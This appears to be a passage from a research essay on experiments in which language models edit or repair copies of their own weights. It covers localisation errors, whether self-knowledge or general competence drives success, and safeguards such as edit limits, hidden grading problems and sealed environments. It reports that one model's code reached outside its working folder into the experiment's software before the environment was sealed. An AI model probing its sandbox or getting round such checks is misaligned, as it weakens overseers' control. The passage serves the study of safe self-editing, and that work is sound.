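Clipping the healthy matrices reduced the recovery by 22 percentage points, or two-fifths of what the repair could have achieved. This reduction directly measures the harm from imprecise localisation. The full repair changed only 0.013% of the weights in the 20 matrices, mostly in the damaged rows, so the harm came from changing very few healthy weights. Clipping may have done so much damage because it changes the largest weights in a matrix, and some networks depend heavily on a few very large weights.

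The model's tests did not reveal this harm because they compared the repaired copy only with the damaged one. The damaged copy scored zero, so the repaired copy's 26.7% in the last test looked like a clear success. A test of the named matrix alone would have shown that the other changes were harmful, but the published steps of the session include no such test, although the model had used only 12 of its 20 forward passes.

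The fault was also unusually easy to find. Noise at 20 or 60 times the normal spread barely changed the model's accuracy, so the researchers used more, which made the damaged matrix stand out from every other. An edit that removed a model's caution might not stand out this way.

The smaller models still missed the damage in their own copies, even with accurate measurements. The 9B model's code printed the spread of every matrix, but the model did not report that the damaged matrix's spread was about eight times as large as any other's. The 4B model identified the first layer its code printed as the damaged one, but the damage was six layers earlier.

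*Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) shows that a fixed procedure can find this kind of damage without a language model. The procedure computes the same ratio of largest to median weight, and a similar ratio for whole rows, then clips the matrix that stands out most. It keeps the change only if a test on separate data shows an improvement, and otherwise restores the old weights. In five trials on a damaged image network, the procedure succeeded every time, in about a second. A 27B language model writing its own code succeeded three times and took about two minutes.

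Based on the published ratios, Yao's procedure would probably have clipped the matrix in layer 30 and left the other 19 unchanged. The procedure contains no representation of itself. Its designer supplied the knowledge of what such faults look like and a suitable repair.

### Did the large model succeed because it knew itself?

The models that guessed broke themselves, while the 27B model, which measured its hidden states, improved. This seems to support the claim about self-knowledge, but the 27B model was also better at almost everything else the task required. It wrote code that ran, designed broader tests and changed its approach when an edit failed. The 4B model could have stopped making edits that scored 0% by acting on its test results, without any knowledge of its internals. Fan and colleagues similarly write that scale adds "the experiment around the edit rather than the edit itself".

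The evidence is also thin, because each smaller model completed only one session on its own weights. Two experiments could separate self-knowledge from general competence, but the study includes neither. One would give the 4B model the equivalent, in its own network, of the direction that the 27B model measured in its layer 8, and check whether the 4B model then edited safely. The other would withhold hidden states from the 27B model, so that it had to rely on tests alone.

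The knowledge that the 27B model did acquire came from measurements. Its code loaded recorded hidden states from files, averaged them and subtracted one average from another. Another model with the same files could have done the same calculation, so the edit did not require introspection. It was still reflexive in Koch's sense, because the model's representation of its layers helped it choose the change.

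A model might still interpret its own recorded states better than another model would. The study cannot show whether self-editing has any advantage, because it has no session in which a model edits a different network with the same tools. The large gains that stronger models achieved on small ones do not settle this either, because the small models had far more room to improve.

Ling and colleagues made a related comparison between two versions of their experiment. In one, each accepted edit changed both the model that solved problems and the model that proposed the next edit. In the other, the original model proposed every edit and only the solver changed. The two versions did about equally well on average, so there was no clear benefit to the editor being the same network as the one it edited. But in both versions the editor understood little about the network it was editing, and a more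 capable editor might have benefited.

### The editor kept its original weights

Throughout each session, the model reasoned and wrote code using its original weights, and its edits affected only the copy it was testing. In the repair sessions, an undamaged model was therefore repairing a damaged copy, so Fan and colleagues' comparison to a physician treating their own illness doesn't quite fit. The damaged copy lost the numbers in the problems it read and could hardly have carried out the repair itself.

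The 9B model's edit shows how much this protection matters. If the edited weights had replaced the editor during the session, the next turn would probably have been garbled text, and the model could not have written the code to undo the change. This illustrates premise 4, that some damage removes the ability to repair damage. It didn't happen in the experiment because the original weights were still there.

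Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, went further by letting the editor change between rounds. Their model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote eight candidate edits in each of five rounds. An outside program graded the candidates on 500 hidden problems and merged the best one if it improved the score. The edited model then wrote the next set. Accuracy on these problems rose by 1.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 percentage points in the first four rounds and did not rise in the fifth.

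On a separate test set, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. The gain may be partly chance, since the comparable tests by Fan and colleagues had margins of error of roughly 1.5 points, with about as many problems and twice as many answers to each. Zhang and Li's results show that a model can change itself several times and still write usable edits. They do not show that the edited model became better at editing, because Zhang and Li ran no version with a fixed editor.

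The safeguards do not depend on the model understanding itself. No edit may change a matrix by more than 10%, measured by its norm. The model cannot read the problems used to decide whether to keep an edit, and people can reverse any accepted edit. These limits reduce the harm a mistaken self-model can do, as does testing an edit on a copy.

In the first sessions run by Fan and colleagues, nothing prevented the model's code from reading files outside its working folder, including the software that ran the experiment. The researchers checked all 573 code runs and found that no model had opened a weight file, a record of the damage or a test problem, though the 2B model had imported part of the session software and created an empty folder beside it. The researchers sealed the Python environment for the second set of sessions, so the checking procedure no longer depended on the model leaving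 it alone.

### Effects outside mathematics

The model used only written mathematics to develop the repair, but the repair also restored most of the damaged copy's ability to solve image problems. When the researchers tested six sets of these problems, the damaged copy solved 7.3%, the repaired copy 70.2% and the undamaged model 84.3%.

They did not run a similar test on the edits that the model made to its healthy weights. The new problems used to test those edits came from the same pool of mathematics questions as the practice problems. Making the memory fade faster in 48 of the 64 layers might, for example, make the model worse at remembering a detail from early in a long document. The other 16 layers use ordinary attention and might compensate, but a mathematics score would not show whether they do.

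Fan and colleagues recommend that people evaluate every new version a model makes of itself, for safety as well as for the task, and that a person approve it before use. The reviewer would then have to work out which other abilities depend on how fast the memory fades, and the model's own tests on mathematics problems would help little with that.
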